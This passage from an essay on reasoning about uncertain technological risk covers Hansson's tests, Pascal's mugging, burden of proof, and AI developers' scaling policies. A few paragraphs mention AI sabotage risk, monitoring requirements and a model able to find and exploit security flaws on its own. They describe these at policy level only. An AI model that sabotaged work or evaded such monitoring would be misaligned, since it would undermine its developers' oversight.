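Another problem is that people can construct mere possibility arguments without limit. Almost any action could cause a quarrel that eventually leads to war, and so could doing nothing. Anyone who considers only the possibilities that somebody happens to mention will therefore get an arbitrary answer. The answer will also be biased if they notice only the possibilities that suit their existing opinion, or if only one side has well-funded or passionate campaigners.

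Sometimes a speaker can give a probability instead of only a possibility. In one of Hansson's examples, one person says that cigarettes can kill, and another replies that, according to the newspapers, eggs, meat and milk can too. The first answers that about half of all smokers die early because they smoke. Nobody has such figures for a machine that does not exist, so Hansson proposes two tests that don't need them.

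In the *test of alternative effects*, we look for an opposite result that A could also have. The argument fails if this result is at least as plausible and as important as B. For example, some people oppose insect-sized flying robots because armies could attack with them. But armies could also use them to gather intelligence, and war might become less likely if each side knew more about the other. An opponent can answer that terrorists might use the robots too, and a supporter can reply that the robots would help to find terrorists. Hansson leaves the dispute open, but by then both sides are examining how people would use the robots.

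Under the *test of alternative causes*, the argument fails if a result at least as important as B is no less plausible without A. Some critics fear a "nano divide" between people with and without nanotechnology. Hansson replies that any useful new technology can create such a divide, including whatever would receive the money instead. He applies the same test to the hope that nanotechnology will provide cheap desalination. Biotechnology or something else might provide it, so without a credible outline of a solution, the hope supports research in general rather than nanotechnology in particular.

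Hansson counts one result as "not less plausible" than another if we cannot tell which is more plausible. This resembles the principle of indifference, but he uses it more cautiously. If the opposite results matter equally, he concludes only that the original argument fails, not that the opposite conclusion is right. This reasoning does not require giving either result a probability of one half.

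### Testing the case for preparing for human-level AI

A government in 2003 might have heard a positive mere possibility argument for preparing for human-level machines. The argument is that preparing can prevent a catastrophe and preventing one would be good, so the government should prepare.

To apply the test of alternative effects, the government looks for a bad result that its preparations could have and compares it with the good result it wants. Public warnings might convince rival states that the machines would be powerful, and so start a race to build them. If the government prepares only by making speeches and writing reports, it may be unable to say whether these are more likely to prevent a catastrophe or to hasten one. Hastening a catastrophe is about as bad as preventing one is good, so the argument for speeches fails the test. Research on how to stop a malfunctioning machine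 might also encourage rivals, but it is much more directly connected to preventing harm. The argument for this research passes, unless somebody finds a more plausible way it could backfire.

To apply the test of alternative causes, the government considers what would happen if it did not prepare. Engineers might prevent the catastrophe anyway by solving the problem later, when they knew how the machines worked. In 2003 nobody knew whether the first human-level machine would be a copied brain or something different. Safety research designed for copied brains might therefore have been no more useful than ordinary computer science research, and the argument for it fails in the same way as the one about desalination. Preparations that would help with any design, such as a law giving inspectors access to dangerous machines, have a better chance of passing the test, especially if they take too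 long to leave until later.

The government can apply the same test to the reasons for concern. The worry that intelligent machines will increase inequality fails if it rests only on some people getting the machines before others, because that is true of any valuable technology. Bostrom's suggestion that the machines might act as independent agents with plans of their own passes the test, because nobody has the same worry about a new drug or a desalination plant.

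Together, the two tests rule out some ways the government could spend money, but neither determines how much it should spend. Both depend on what the government knows about the technology. They are easier to apply now than in 2003 because developers can try safety measures on working AI systems.

### Hansson's five steps

In 2011 Hansson made the two tests part of a longer procedure for decisions about technologies whose effects nobody can predict. The procedure begins with a search for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions, so that the decision does not depend only on the possibilities somebody has already mentioned.

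Scientists then examine the arguments, and may refute some of them or make them more specific. In 1969, for example, some people feared that "polywater", a supposed form of water, would convert all the natural water on Earth into more of itself and end life. Some proposed precautions, but the claim was chemically implausible, and researchers soon showed that the substance did not exist. Scientists can also make a possibility irrelevant without disproving it. Hansson notes that nobody can prove with absolute certainty that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine never contributes to autism. It is just as possible that the vaccine protects against autism, or that strawberry ice cream causes it, since studies have found no difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people and nobody has described a plausible mechanism.

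The third step is to apply the two tests to the arguments that remain. The fourth is to judge how serious the surviving possibilities are. A possibility is more serious if the technology is very new, its effects have no clear limit in space or time, and it interferes with complex systems. A human-level machine would meet all these conditions, because nothing like it has existed, anybody with the hardware could copy it, and it would affect the whole economy.

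The last step is *hypothetical retrospection*, which means looking for a course of action that people could defend afterwards, whatever happened. A government that spent 1 unit on preparing in 2003 could defend that decision even if no machine ever arrived. A government that banned most computer research would find this much harder. If a government did nothing and a catastrophe followed, it would have to explain why it hadn't thought the precaution was worth 1 unit.

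Restrictions are especially hard to defend in retrospect if they outlast the reasons for them. In the early 1980s, many countries permanently banned men who have sex with men from giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Hansson reports that better tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, and quite a few countries reduced it to twelve months. Many others kept it, although it gave no extra protection and made donors scarcer. A government considering a restriction should therefore count as a disadvantage the chance that nobody will lift it in time.

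### Pascal's mugging

The threshold *c*/(*aL*) approaches zero as the possible loss grows. If the loss in the first example were a trillion units instead of 1,000, the precaution would be worthwhile at a probability of one in 100 billion. Someone who is free to assume any loss can therefore justify almost any precaution.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, which extends exponents, 3^^3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes. The stranger's number is far larger still. The number in a short threat can therefore grow much faster than the threat's probability shrinks. Yudkowsky writes that most people would laugh and walk away, but he worries about an AI programmed to multiply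 probabilities by stakes.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to reward him by magic. Pascal admits that the mugger may have magic powers, but puts the probability that he has them and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10¹⁸. Multiplying this number by the probability gives an expected 100 happy days, which is more than the one Pascal would lose, so he hands over the wallet.

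Pascal's mistake, if he makes one, is to let a large enough reward make up for any probability above zero, a view philosophers call *fanaticism*. He does not confuse possibility with probability or treat the two outcomes as equally likely. The Effective Altruism Forum post *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* calls Bostrom's dialogue a compelling argument that fanaticism is absurd. Bostrom's 2003 argument about machine intelligence does not need fanaticism, because he claimed the probability was substantial.

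One reply is that larger promises are less credible. Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger will return ten times the contents of the wallet, but a much lower chance that he will return 2,000 times the contents, because he doubts that the mugger has that much money. If the probability always fell at least as fast as the promise grew, the mugger could gain nothing by promising more. That assumption is reasonable for money, but it is less clear why somebody with magic powers would find a thousand quadrillion happy days so much harder to provide than one quadrillion.

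Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, suggest a reply that resembles Hansson's tests. The mugger has drawn Pascal's attention to one tiny chance of a great reward, but there may be many others that nobody has mentioned, including the chance that Pascal would get the same reward for keeping his wallet. If these are symmetrical with the mugger's offer, Pascal can discount the offer. However, as Yudkowsky had noticed, the possibilities have to balance almost perfectly, because with stakes this large even a minute difference between their probabilities would determine what Pascal should do.

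### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

A simpler solution is to ignore any probability below a certain limit. Jean d'Alembert proposed this in 1761 and the Comte de Buffon in 1777, and a few philosophers have recently revived the idea. If the limit is one in a million, Pascal can treat the mugger's offer as worthless however much the mugger promises.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* gives two objections to ignoring risks whose probability falls below some limit. Any limit seems arbitrary, since nobody can explain why it should not be ten times higher or lower. The result also depends on how people describe the risk. A risk of 1 in 100 per century is the same as one of about 1 in 5 billion per minute, so the limit could require people to ignore the risk under one description and act on it under the other.

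A 12.5% chance that a human-level machine will arrive within fifty years, spread evenly, is about 1 in 146,000 for each day. Somebody who ignored every probability below one in 100,000 would ignore the machine every day, even though they would consider a one-in-eight chance over the whole period well worth attention. The obvious fix is to apply the limit to the total probability of the outcome over the period that the decision affects. The result then no longer depends on whether that period is divided into days or minutes, but people still have to decide which events count as the same outcome. If there were a million different, independent catastrophes, each with a one-in-a-million chance, a person who ignored all of them would face a 63% chance that at least one would happen.

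*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that every way of avoiding fanaticism has severe drawbacks. One is that we must refuse exchanges that look attractive. Suppose someone offers to make a prize ten times better if we accept a 1% reduction in our chance of winning it. This seems a good exchange, and so does the next one. But after 2,000 such exchanges, a prize we were certain to win has become one we have about a two in a billion chance of winning, so anyone who wants to avoid that result has to refuse at some point. Wilkinson adds that those who reject fanaticism must sometimes let their choices depend on remote events they cannot affect, such as events in ancient Egypt.

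Putting an upper limit on how good or bad an outcome can be would also stop the mugger. But Kosonen (2022) shows in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that if we also measure an outcome's value by adding up how well everybody fares, such a limit can commit us to options that are better for nobody and worse for some people. No proposal seems free of such results. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* (2025), which compares several of them, sensibly concludes that even if fanaticism is right in theory, people will have to accept some limits in practice.

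Most decisions about technology do not depend on solving this problem. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or try to reduce them. It suggests one in a million as a very conservative lower limit for probabilities worth acting on, and mentions one in 10 billion as a probability that seems too small. Someone who acts on a danger they put at one in 1,000 is therefore not falling for Pascal's mugging, though their money may be better spent elsewhere.

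The boundary is harder to draw when a danger is realistic but one person's influence on it is tiny. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer and appeals to the minute chance that buying it will affect the long-term future of humanity. The threats to humanity in this version are real, and only their connection with the beer is far-fetched. A government that puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% must therefore also ask how likely its precaution is to make a difference, which is *a* in the formula.

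Anyone who dismisses Bostrom's argument as Pascal's mugging has to defend a very low probability. By Davidson's method, a one-in-a-million chance of building a human-level machine between 2006 and 2056 implies a 50% chance, as judged in 1956, that the work would take about 50 million years or more.

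## Who has to prove what when the evidence is thin

A sceptic who puts the chance of human-level machines at one in a million may refuse to defend the figure, arguing that people who predict new technologies should supply the evidence. A believer may reply that the sceptic has proved nothing either. They are arguing about the *burden of proof*, which determines who loses when the evidence is too weak to settle a question. In a criminal trial the prosecution has the burden, so a jury that is still unsure must acquit.

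### Arguments from ignorance

An acquittal does not show that the defendant is innocent. Anyone who thinks it does is making an *argument from ignorance*, which treats the lack of proof for one answer as proof of the other. The same reasoning could lead someone to conclude that there is life on Jupiter's moon Europa, because nobody has disproved it, or that there is none, because nobody has proved it. Both premises are true but the conclusions contradict each other, so the reasoning cannot be reliable.

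Lack of evidence counts against a claim when somebody has looked in a way that would probably have found some if the claim were true. Suppose you think there is an even chance of a mouse in your kitchen, and you set a trap that catches a mouse on 80% of nights if there is one. If the trap is empty in the morning, the probability of a mouse falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. With a trap that works on only 5% of nights, it falls to about 49%. If you never set a trap, catching nothing leaves it at 50%.

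In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander recalls that when people worried the new coronavirus might spread between humans, doctors searched the literature, found that nobody had studied the question, and announced that there was no evidence of such spread. They also had no evidence that the virus *couldn't* spread between humans, but they treated that as the default and thought it needed no evidence.

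The failure of AI research before 2003 is some evidence that its goal cannot be achieved, but it is weak evidence against anyone who expected the work to take a century.

### The test for status quo bias

Nordmann first accuses Bostrom of shifting the burden of proof on a different subject, enhancing human intelligence. Bostrom and Toby Ord had proposed a test for whether opponents of enhancement show *status quo bias*, an inappropriate preference for things as they are. The test, as Nordmann describes it, treats intelligence as a quantity that could go up or down. Someone who resists an increase as much as a decrease seems to believe that intelligence is already at its best possible level. Bostrom and Ord argue that such a person has no other good defence, and so is probably just favouring the status quo.

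A town council that rejects both a higher and a lower speed limit could easily pass a test like this. It may have chosen 30 miles an hour after studying accidents, or it may think new signs would cost too much. Nobody chose the present level of human intelligence, so an opponent of enhancement has to look harder for a reason to keep it.

Nordmann thinks the test offers a false choice between believing that human nature cannot be improved and endorsing enhancement. He also thinks it reverses the burden of proof. People who want the public to act on a problem usually have to show that the problem exists, but under the test, people who decline to prepare for an unknown future have to show that they are not biased. He directs the same criticism at opponents of enhancement who accept this burden and write long arguments against enhancement.

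As Nordmann presents it, though, the test is about whether more intelligence would be good, and a person can answer that while thinking that nobody will ever find a way to provide it. It is fair to ask for reasons from someone who says that enhancement would be bad, but someone who ignores the subject because it seems remote has made no such claim and need not answer a charge of bias. Nordmann's complaint is right if anyone uses the test to demand preparation, because bias among the sceptics is no evidence that the technology is coming.

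### The comparison with creationism

Nordmann likens both this reversal and Bostrom's reasoning about machine intelligence to the creationist's demand for absolute proof of evolution.

The creationist notices that neither theory is certain but ignores how much evidence each one has. Fossils, genetics and the distribution of species all support evolution, and a biologist might put the odds in its favour at a million to one or higher. The creationist's argument works only if people treat those odds as even because both fall short of certainty.

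Sceptics about machine intelligence had no evidence comparable to the evidence against creationism. Their best evidence was the record of failure. With Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability, that record gave odds of seven to one against machine intelligence arriving in the fifty years after 2006. Someone who treated arrival and non-arrival as equally likely would have had the odds wrong by a factor of seven, whereas the creationist has them wrong by a factor of a million. Nordmann describes a real fallacy, but his comparison makes the sceptics' case look much stronger than it was.

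If neither side had any evidence, the comparison would fail altogether, because creationism does badly against evolution only when we look at the evidence. Neither side could then win by pointing out that the other had no proof. Anyone who claimed that the machine would exist by 2050, or that it would not, would have to give reasons, but someone who made neither claim would have nothing to justify. By this standard, Bostrom was entitled to say that describing 2050 without such machines involves a big assumption, but so does describing it with them.

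Governments cannot stay neutral in the same way, because doing nothing about a technology is a decision, whatever the government believes. How much evidence a government should demand depends on the cost of the proposal. With the invented costs in the previous section, a study was worth funding if the probability of the loss was above 0.1%, but restrictions on research needed a probability above 10%. People who want restrictions therefore have far more to prove than people who want a study, so there is no single burden of proof for a technology as a whole.

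### The comparison with global warming

Nordmann takes global warming as his model of how to proceed. People who wanted action on it had to produce evidence that the threat was real, and their case did not depend on any entirely new capability or scientific breakthrough. He considers the claim that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if the present warming continues. The claim has the "if and then" form he criticises elsewhere, but he finds it harmless because people responded by asking whether the trend would continue and whether they could stop it, and nobody called for ethical reflection on life under water. He adds that people are probably not doing enough about the trend.

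This is a good standard for expensive responses, but it cannot apply to research. Scientists had to measure temperatures for years before they could show a trend, and somebody had to pay them while the danger was still a suspicion. Nordmann would probably agree, since he complains that Bostrom asks people to consider the consequences of intelligent machines "instead of seeking better information".

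Bostrom's article also meets part of the standard. Computing power had a measured trend, and he asked how long that trend would have to continue. His case did depend on new capabilities in software, where he had no such trend.

### Cowen's argument for going ahead

Other people treat uncertainty as a reason to worry less. In an essay first posted on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that existential risk from AI, roughly the danger that it could destroy humanity, should not be a major concern.

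Cowen argues that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea of what it would change, for good or ill, and that the same was true of fossil fuels. He infers that nobody can predict the longer-term effects of AI, and he recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He therefore considers existential risk a distant possibility, "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine".

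Cowen also argues that disaster can look more likely than it is because destruction is easier to describe than how a whole society would adapt to a new technology. As a result, he thinks, people become more pessimistic the longer they argue about the future. He warns especially against nine-part arguments for doom. He gives no figures, but if each of nine steps had an 80% chance of being right given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all nine were right would be about 13%.

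Cowen's best argument does not depend on disaster being unlikely. He imagines a reader asking him whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land. He replies that staying on the ground is not an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. He argues that stopping AI would leave people with radical uncertainty but without the benefits, which might include help against other existential risks. He also sees no prospect of an international agreement, so if Americans waited, China might take the lead. He still supports work on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

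### Alexander and the starship

Alexander finds in Cowen's essay the inference that we have no idea what will happen and "therefore, it'll be fine". He calls this the *Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. His counterexample is a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. The outcome would be about as uncertain as anything could be, and nobody should find that reassuring.

Alexander suggests Cowen might mean that things rarely kill all of humanity, so we should keep the probability very low until somebody gives a strong argument for raising it. He answers that nobody has a record of past starships or superhuman AIs to consult, and that any substitute depends on the choice of reference class.

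Cowen may instead mean that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. Alexander rejects this for the same reason he rejects listing a hundred things the starship might do and then putting its danger at 1%. The remaining interpretation is that Cowen gives anything unproven a probability of zero, which would repeat the doctors' mistake about the coronavirus.

Even if each specific scenario is unlikely, their combined probability can be substantial. If there were twenty ways for AI to cause a disaster, each with a 1% chance, and no two could happen together, the chance of disaster would be 20%. Cowen's point about nine-part arguments works against someone who relies on a single chain of events, but not against someone who thinks many chains end badly.

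Alexander is less fair to the rest of Cowen's essay. Cowen never writes that everything will be fine, and he expects a lot of bad disruption. Alexander's starship example is also no answer to Cowen's claim that there is no safe alternative. A person who saw a 10% chance of disaster from AI could reasonably go ahead with it if stopping it carried a 12% chance of another disaster of the same size.

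But that comparison needs two estimates, and a radical agnostic has neither. Cowen makes a long-term prediction anyway when he writes that the good from the new technology "will considerably outweigh the bad". Alexander therefore has good reason to ask what probability Cowen means by "distant possibility". It might be 1%, or it might be 33%, which is Alexander's own estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. If we knew as little as Cowen says, someone who put the danger at 1% should raise that estimate, just as someone who put it at 99% should lower it.

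### "Cannot rule out" as a company rule

AI developers face the question of proof when they must decide whether to release a model before they know everything it can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company, which develops the Claude models, to checking whether each notably more capable model was safely below certain *capability thresholds*. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it and apply stricter safeguards called ASL-3.

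The rule is about what to do, so Anthropic can follow it without believing that the model is dangerous, just as a jury can acquit without believing that the defendant is innocent. This distinguishes the rule from an argument from ignorance, which it resembles because it leads from "we have not shown that this is safe" to "we will treat it as dangerous".

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards, but said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Automated filters monitored conversations and blocked help with weapons. To make theft harder, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The filters were narrow and were not designed to block single facts that anyone could look up. Anthropic could still remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was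 below the threshold.

A model could meet this burden of proof. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required the stricter safeguards. Anthropic also ruled out the need for the next level up for Opus 4. If no model could have passed, the stricter safeguards would have been required whatever the test results.

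OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI admits in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, its threshold for "High" capability. It classified the system as High anyway. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI then could not release the system until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could be sure they were necessary. OpenAI later gave the same reason for classifying its model gpt-5-thinking as High.

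Tests alone could not have shown that ChatGPT agent lacked a particular ability. OpenAI explains that tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts or further training might bring out abilities that the testers missed. A failed test is therefore hard to interpret when nobody knows how often such tests detect abilities that are present.

### When the tests stop giving an answer

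Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached another of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers. But it said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had therefore promised to report on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model passed the threshold.

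Two weeks later, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy and described a "zone of ambiguity" for biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

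A test can stop being useful when harmless models start to pass it too. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its model is dangerous, and that 95% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones would pass a test of biological knowledge. A pass raises the chance that the model is dangerous to 80%, and a failure lowers it to about 2%. Now suppose that harmless models have also learned a lot of biology, and 80% of them would pass. A pass then raises the chance only from 30% to 34%.

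Anthropic applied the safeguards in these unclear cases, but found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act. A company can take a precaution without proving that the danger is real, but competitors who would have to pay for the same precaution can ask for more evidence.

The policy has since become less specific. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their systems are safe. In it, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show whether a model has passed a threshold. Developers have to prove more as the danger grows. When sabotage by an AI system is merely plausible, a fairly simple argument that the system is not capable enough to carry it out may suffice. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer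 will probably also need monitoring, restrictions and evidence about how the system behaves.

Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but does not commit to all the measures it recommends for the industry unless its competitors adopt them too. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI considers this better than leaving in place promises that the company would not keep. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

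In one case at OpenAI, more evidence did settle the question. In August 2026 the company said that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising its framework and had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Anyone who had read the August statement as meaning that Astra probably wouldn't reach the threshold would have been unprepared for this result less than a month later.

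Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed moving the burden of proof to an earlier stage. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would be *safety cases*, the evidence-based arguments that other safety-critical industries use, though OpenAI doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

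### Threshold, evidence and response

The companies' rules and Bostrom's argument all start from a danger that nobody can rule out, but they differ in how clearly they specify that danger, the evidence that would settle the question, and what people should do in the meantime.

| | Threshold | Evidence that would settle the question | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's argument, 2003 | Human-level machine intelligence within fifty years | None specified | "Serious attention" |
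| Anthropic's rule, 2025 | Significant help with weapons for people with basic training | Tests showing that the model is far enough below the threshold | ASL-3 safeguards |
| OpenAI's rule, 2025 | Meaningful help for a novice in causing severe biological harm | Tests, though they give only a lower bound | No release until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Similar for chemical and biological weapons, with others for sabotage and automated research | A strong argument, with no decisive tests fixed in advance | At least ASL-3 for these weapons; some further measures depend on competitors |

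Bostrom's threshold is clear enough to argue about, even if "human-level" is vaguer than it sounds. He is much less clear about evidence, and never says what a sceptic would have to show before people could reasonably stop paying attention. Since nobody can prove that an invention will not arrive within fifty years, he leaves the sceptic with a burden no one could meet. Nordmann's complaint about the burden of proof is justified on this point. Bostrom is also vague about the response, since "serious attention" could mean anything from a cheap study to restrictions on research.

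The companies had an advantage because they could test an existing model. Nobody in 2003 could test a human-level machine, but people could have tracked the developments on which Bostrom's forecast depended. A government could have agreed to fund a small study every five years, and to stop if computing power levelled off and neuroscientists made no progress beyond their models of the visual cortex. It could also have agreed to consider larger preparations after a working simulation of a whole animal brain, or a program that could learn many unrelated jobs. Sceptics and believers would then have known what evidence could end the studies or justify spending more.

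## What became of the technologies once called incredible

Some of the developments a government could have watched for in 2003 have now happened, and others have not. Nordmann's 2007 paper offers a fair list to check, because he chose his examples before anyone knew how they would turn out. The futures he found incredible included molecular manufacturing, indefinite life extension, communication between brains and computers at the speed of speech, and human-level machine intelligence. By the end of 2026, researchers had achieved neither of the first two and part of the third, and AI had advanced faster than most forecasters expected.

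### Molecular manufacturing and ageing

Nordmann criticised a forecast that put molecular manufacturing 20 to 50 years away, between 2027 and 2057. Nobody has built a general assembler so far, though the forecast has not failed, because its earliest date is still to come. But anyone who had started reorganising the economy for global abundance in 2007 would have been at least twenty years too early.

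Forecasts of indefinite life extension are harder to check because they often have no date. But we could see evidence of success before anyone reached 200, because a treatment that stopped ageing would stop the yearly risk of death from rising with age. Among adults, that risk still doubles roughly every eight years. The longest documented life is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122.

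One prediction that Nordmann took from the *Guardian* was that within 30 years, by about 2036, people would have a life expectancy of 110 and routinely use brain implants and memory enhancements. Life expectancy in the longest-lived countries is now about 85, so it would have to rise by 25 years in the next ten.

### Speaking through an implant

According to the workshop minutes that Nordmann mocked, brain–computer interfaces would go from 40 bits a minute (about one word) in 2006 to the speed of natural speech by 2020. People talk at about 160 words a minute, so the devices would have had to become about 160 times faster in fourteen years.

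*A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) reported decoding speech at 62 words a minute. The previous record, set by a device that decoded handwriting, was 18 words a minute, about a ninth of the speed of conversation.

Unlike the spelling devices, the 2023 device decoded attempted speech. Surgeons placed small arrays of electrodes in a part of the brain that controls the mouth and face. The participant had lost intelligible speech to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that paralyses the muscles, but she could still try to speak. Every 80 milliseconds a neural network estimated which speech sound she was attempting, and a language model worked out the most likely words. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the device had a word error rate of 23.8%.

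Another group reached 78 words a minute in the same year, which the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* calls a record. But that device had a vocabulary of only 1,024 words and, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, decoded a quarter of words incorrectly. Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* describes a slower but more accurate implant that decodes attempted finger movements on a keyboard. One person used it to type 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong.

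The best evidence of practical use comes from *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026). A man with ALS used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He communicated almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute. When he repeated sentences from a screen, the device got more than 99% of the words right if he tried to speak aloud, at about 31 words a minute, and 96.5% if he mouthed them silently, at about 50 words a minute. In daily use, the device got 53% of his sentences exactly right before he made any corrections.

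Twenty years after the minutes, paralysed people can communicate at about a third to a half of conversational speed. The speed rose twentyfold between 2002 and 2006, doubling about every eleven months. It then rose from one word a minute in 2006 to 56 in 2026, doubling about every three and a half years. The assumption in the minutes that the early rate would last was wrong, but a forecast of equal yearly gains would have been much too low, at only about four words a minute by 2020.

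Nordmann's deeper objection was that no existing trend led from controlling a device by concentration to communicating thoughts, because a thought has meaning and may not be an object in one person's brain. The speech implants do not refute him, since they decode attempted movements of the mouth. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* describes a device that comes closer, because it decodes sentences people only imagine saying. It got between 14% and 33% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, and between 26% and 54% with 125,000 words. But even these are words that a person deliberately forms. Nordmann was right that reading thoughts is a different problem, but implants can give people back something like speech without solving it.

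The ethical question about privacy has also arisen in a modest form. The man in Card's study could switch on a "privacy mode" when he did not want the researchers to record his brain data.

### Bostrom's supercomputer

Bostrom expected the best supercomputer to reach his high estimate of the brain's processing power, 100 billion MIPS (10¹⁷ instructions a second), before 2019. In June 2018 the American machine Summit took first place in the TOP500 ranking with about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (arithmetic with decimal numbers) a second. Floating-point operations are not the same as instructions, so the comparison is rough, but the forecast was accurate.

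Two errors in Bostrom's forecast cancelled out. He expected IBM's Blue Gene to pass 10¹⁵ operations a second in about 2005, but it reached only about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ that year. Another IBM machine, Roadrunner, was the first to pass 10¹⁵, in 2008. Bostrom also assumed that speeds would double every two years, but between Roadrunner and Summit they doubled about every seventeen months, partly because governments paid for larger machines.

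Bostrom allowed a few more years before researchers in artificial intelligence could use this much computing power, which was also about right. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, which it released in 2020. A computer performing 10¹⁷ operations a second would need about 36 days to do the same training.

Developers created the software by training large artificial neural networks, which resemble the brain only loosely, on enormous amounts of text and then rewarding them for solving problems. Bostrom did not describe this route, which involved neither copying the brain's design in detail nor scanning a frozen brain with tiny machines. He had allowed for methods "that we have not yet thought of", and he correctly expected the system to learn instead of following hand-written rules. But the software did not result from the progress in neuroscience that he offered as his main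 evidence on software.

### What AI can do in late 2026

AI systems now do mathematics at a level that few people, if any, can match. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by September these systems scored 94% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with answers that a computer can check. In the same month AI seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which a mathematical institute had offered a million dollars each, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

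AI can also carry out long pieces of work on a computer. The research group METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. In April 2026 the best systems could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time, and Todd thought they were on course to reach about six hours by the end of the year.

AI systems are also nearly as good as experts at forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be chance. A year earlier, the professionals had won by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals in the 2026 contest still beat every individual AI system.

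Whether this amounts to human-level machine intelligence depends on the definition.

| Definition | Met in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Bostrom: "general-purpose smartness" of the kind humans pride themselves on | Yes |
| Able to do the intellectual work humans can do | For much of it, but not reliably for long projects |
| Davidson: virtually any cognitive task, as well as any human and at no greater cost | No |
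| Grace and colleagues: every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | No |
| Grace and colleagues: every occupation, better and more cheaply | No, since many occupations also need physical skill |

In 2003 Bostrom wrote that nothing "even resembles an intelligent machine", which is no longer true. A single system can now prove theorems, write software, translate and discuss law. Most people in 2003 would have called that general-purpose intelligence. Stricter definitions require a machine to match the best people at nearly everything, and a system that fails one time in five at a task of several hours does not meet them. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or GDP. This is further evidence that AI does not meet the stricter definitions, since machines that could do every task better and more cheaply probably would have had such effects.

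More than twenty of Bostrom's fifty years remain, so a machine may still meet even the strict definitions in time. By the loose definition, the machine arrived in about half the time he allowed.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

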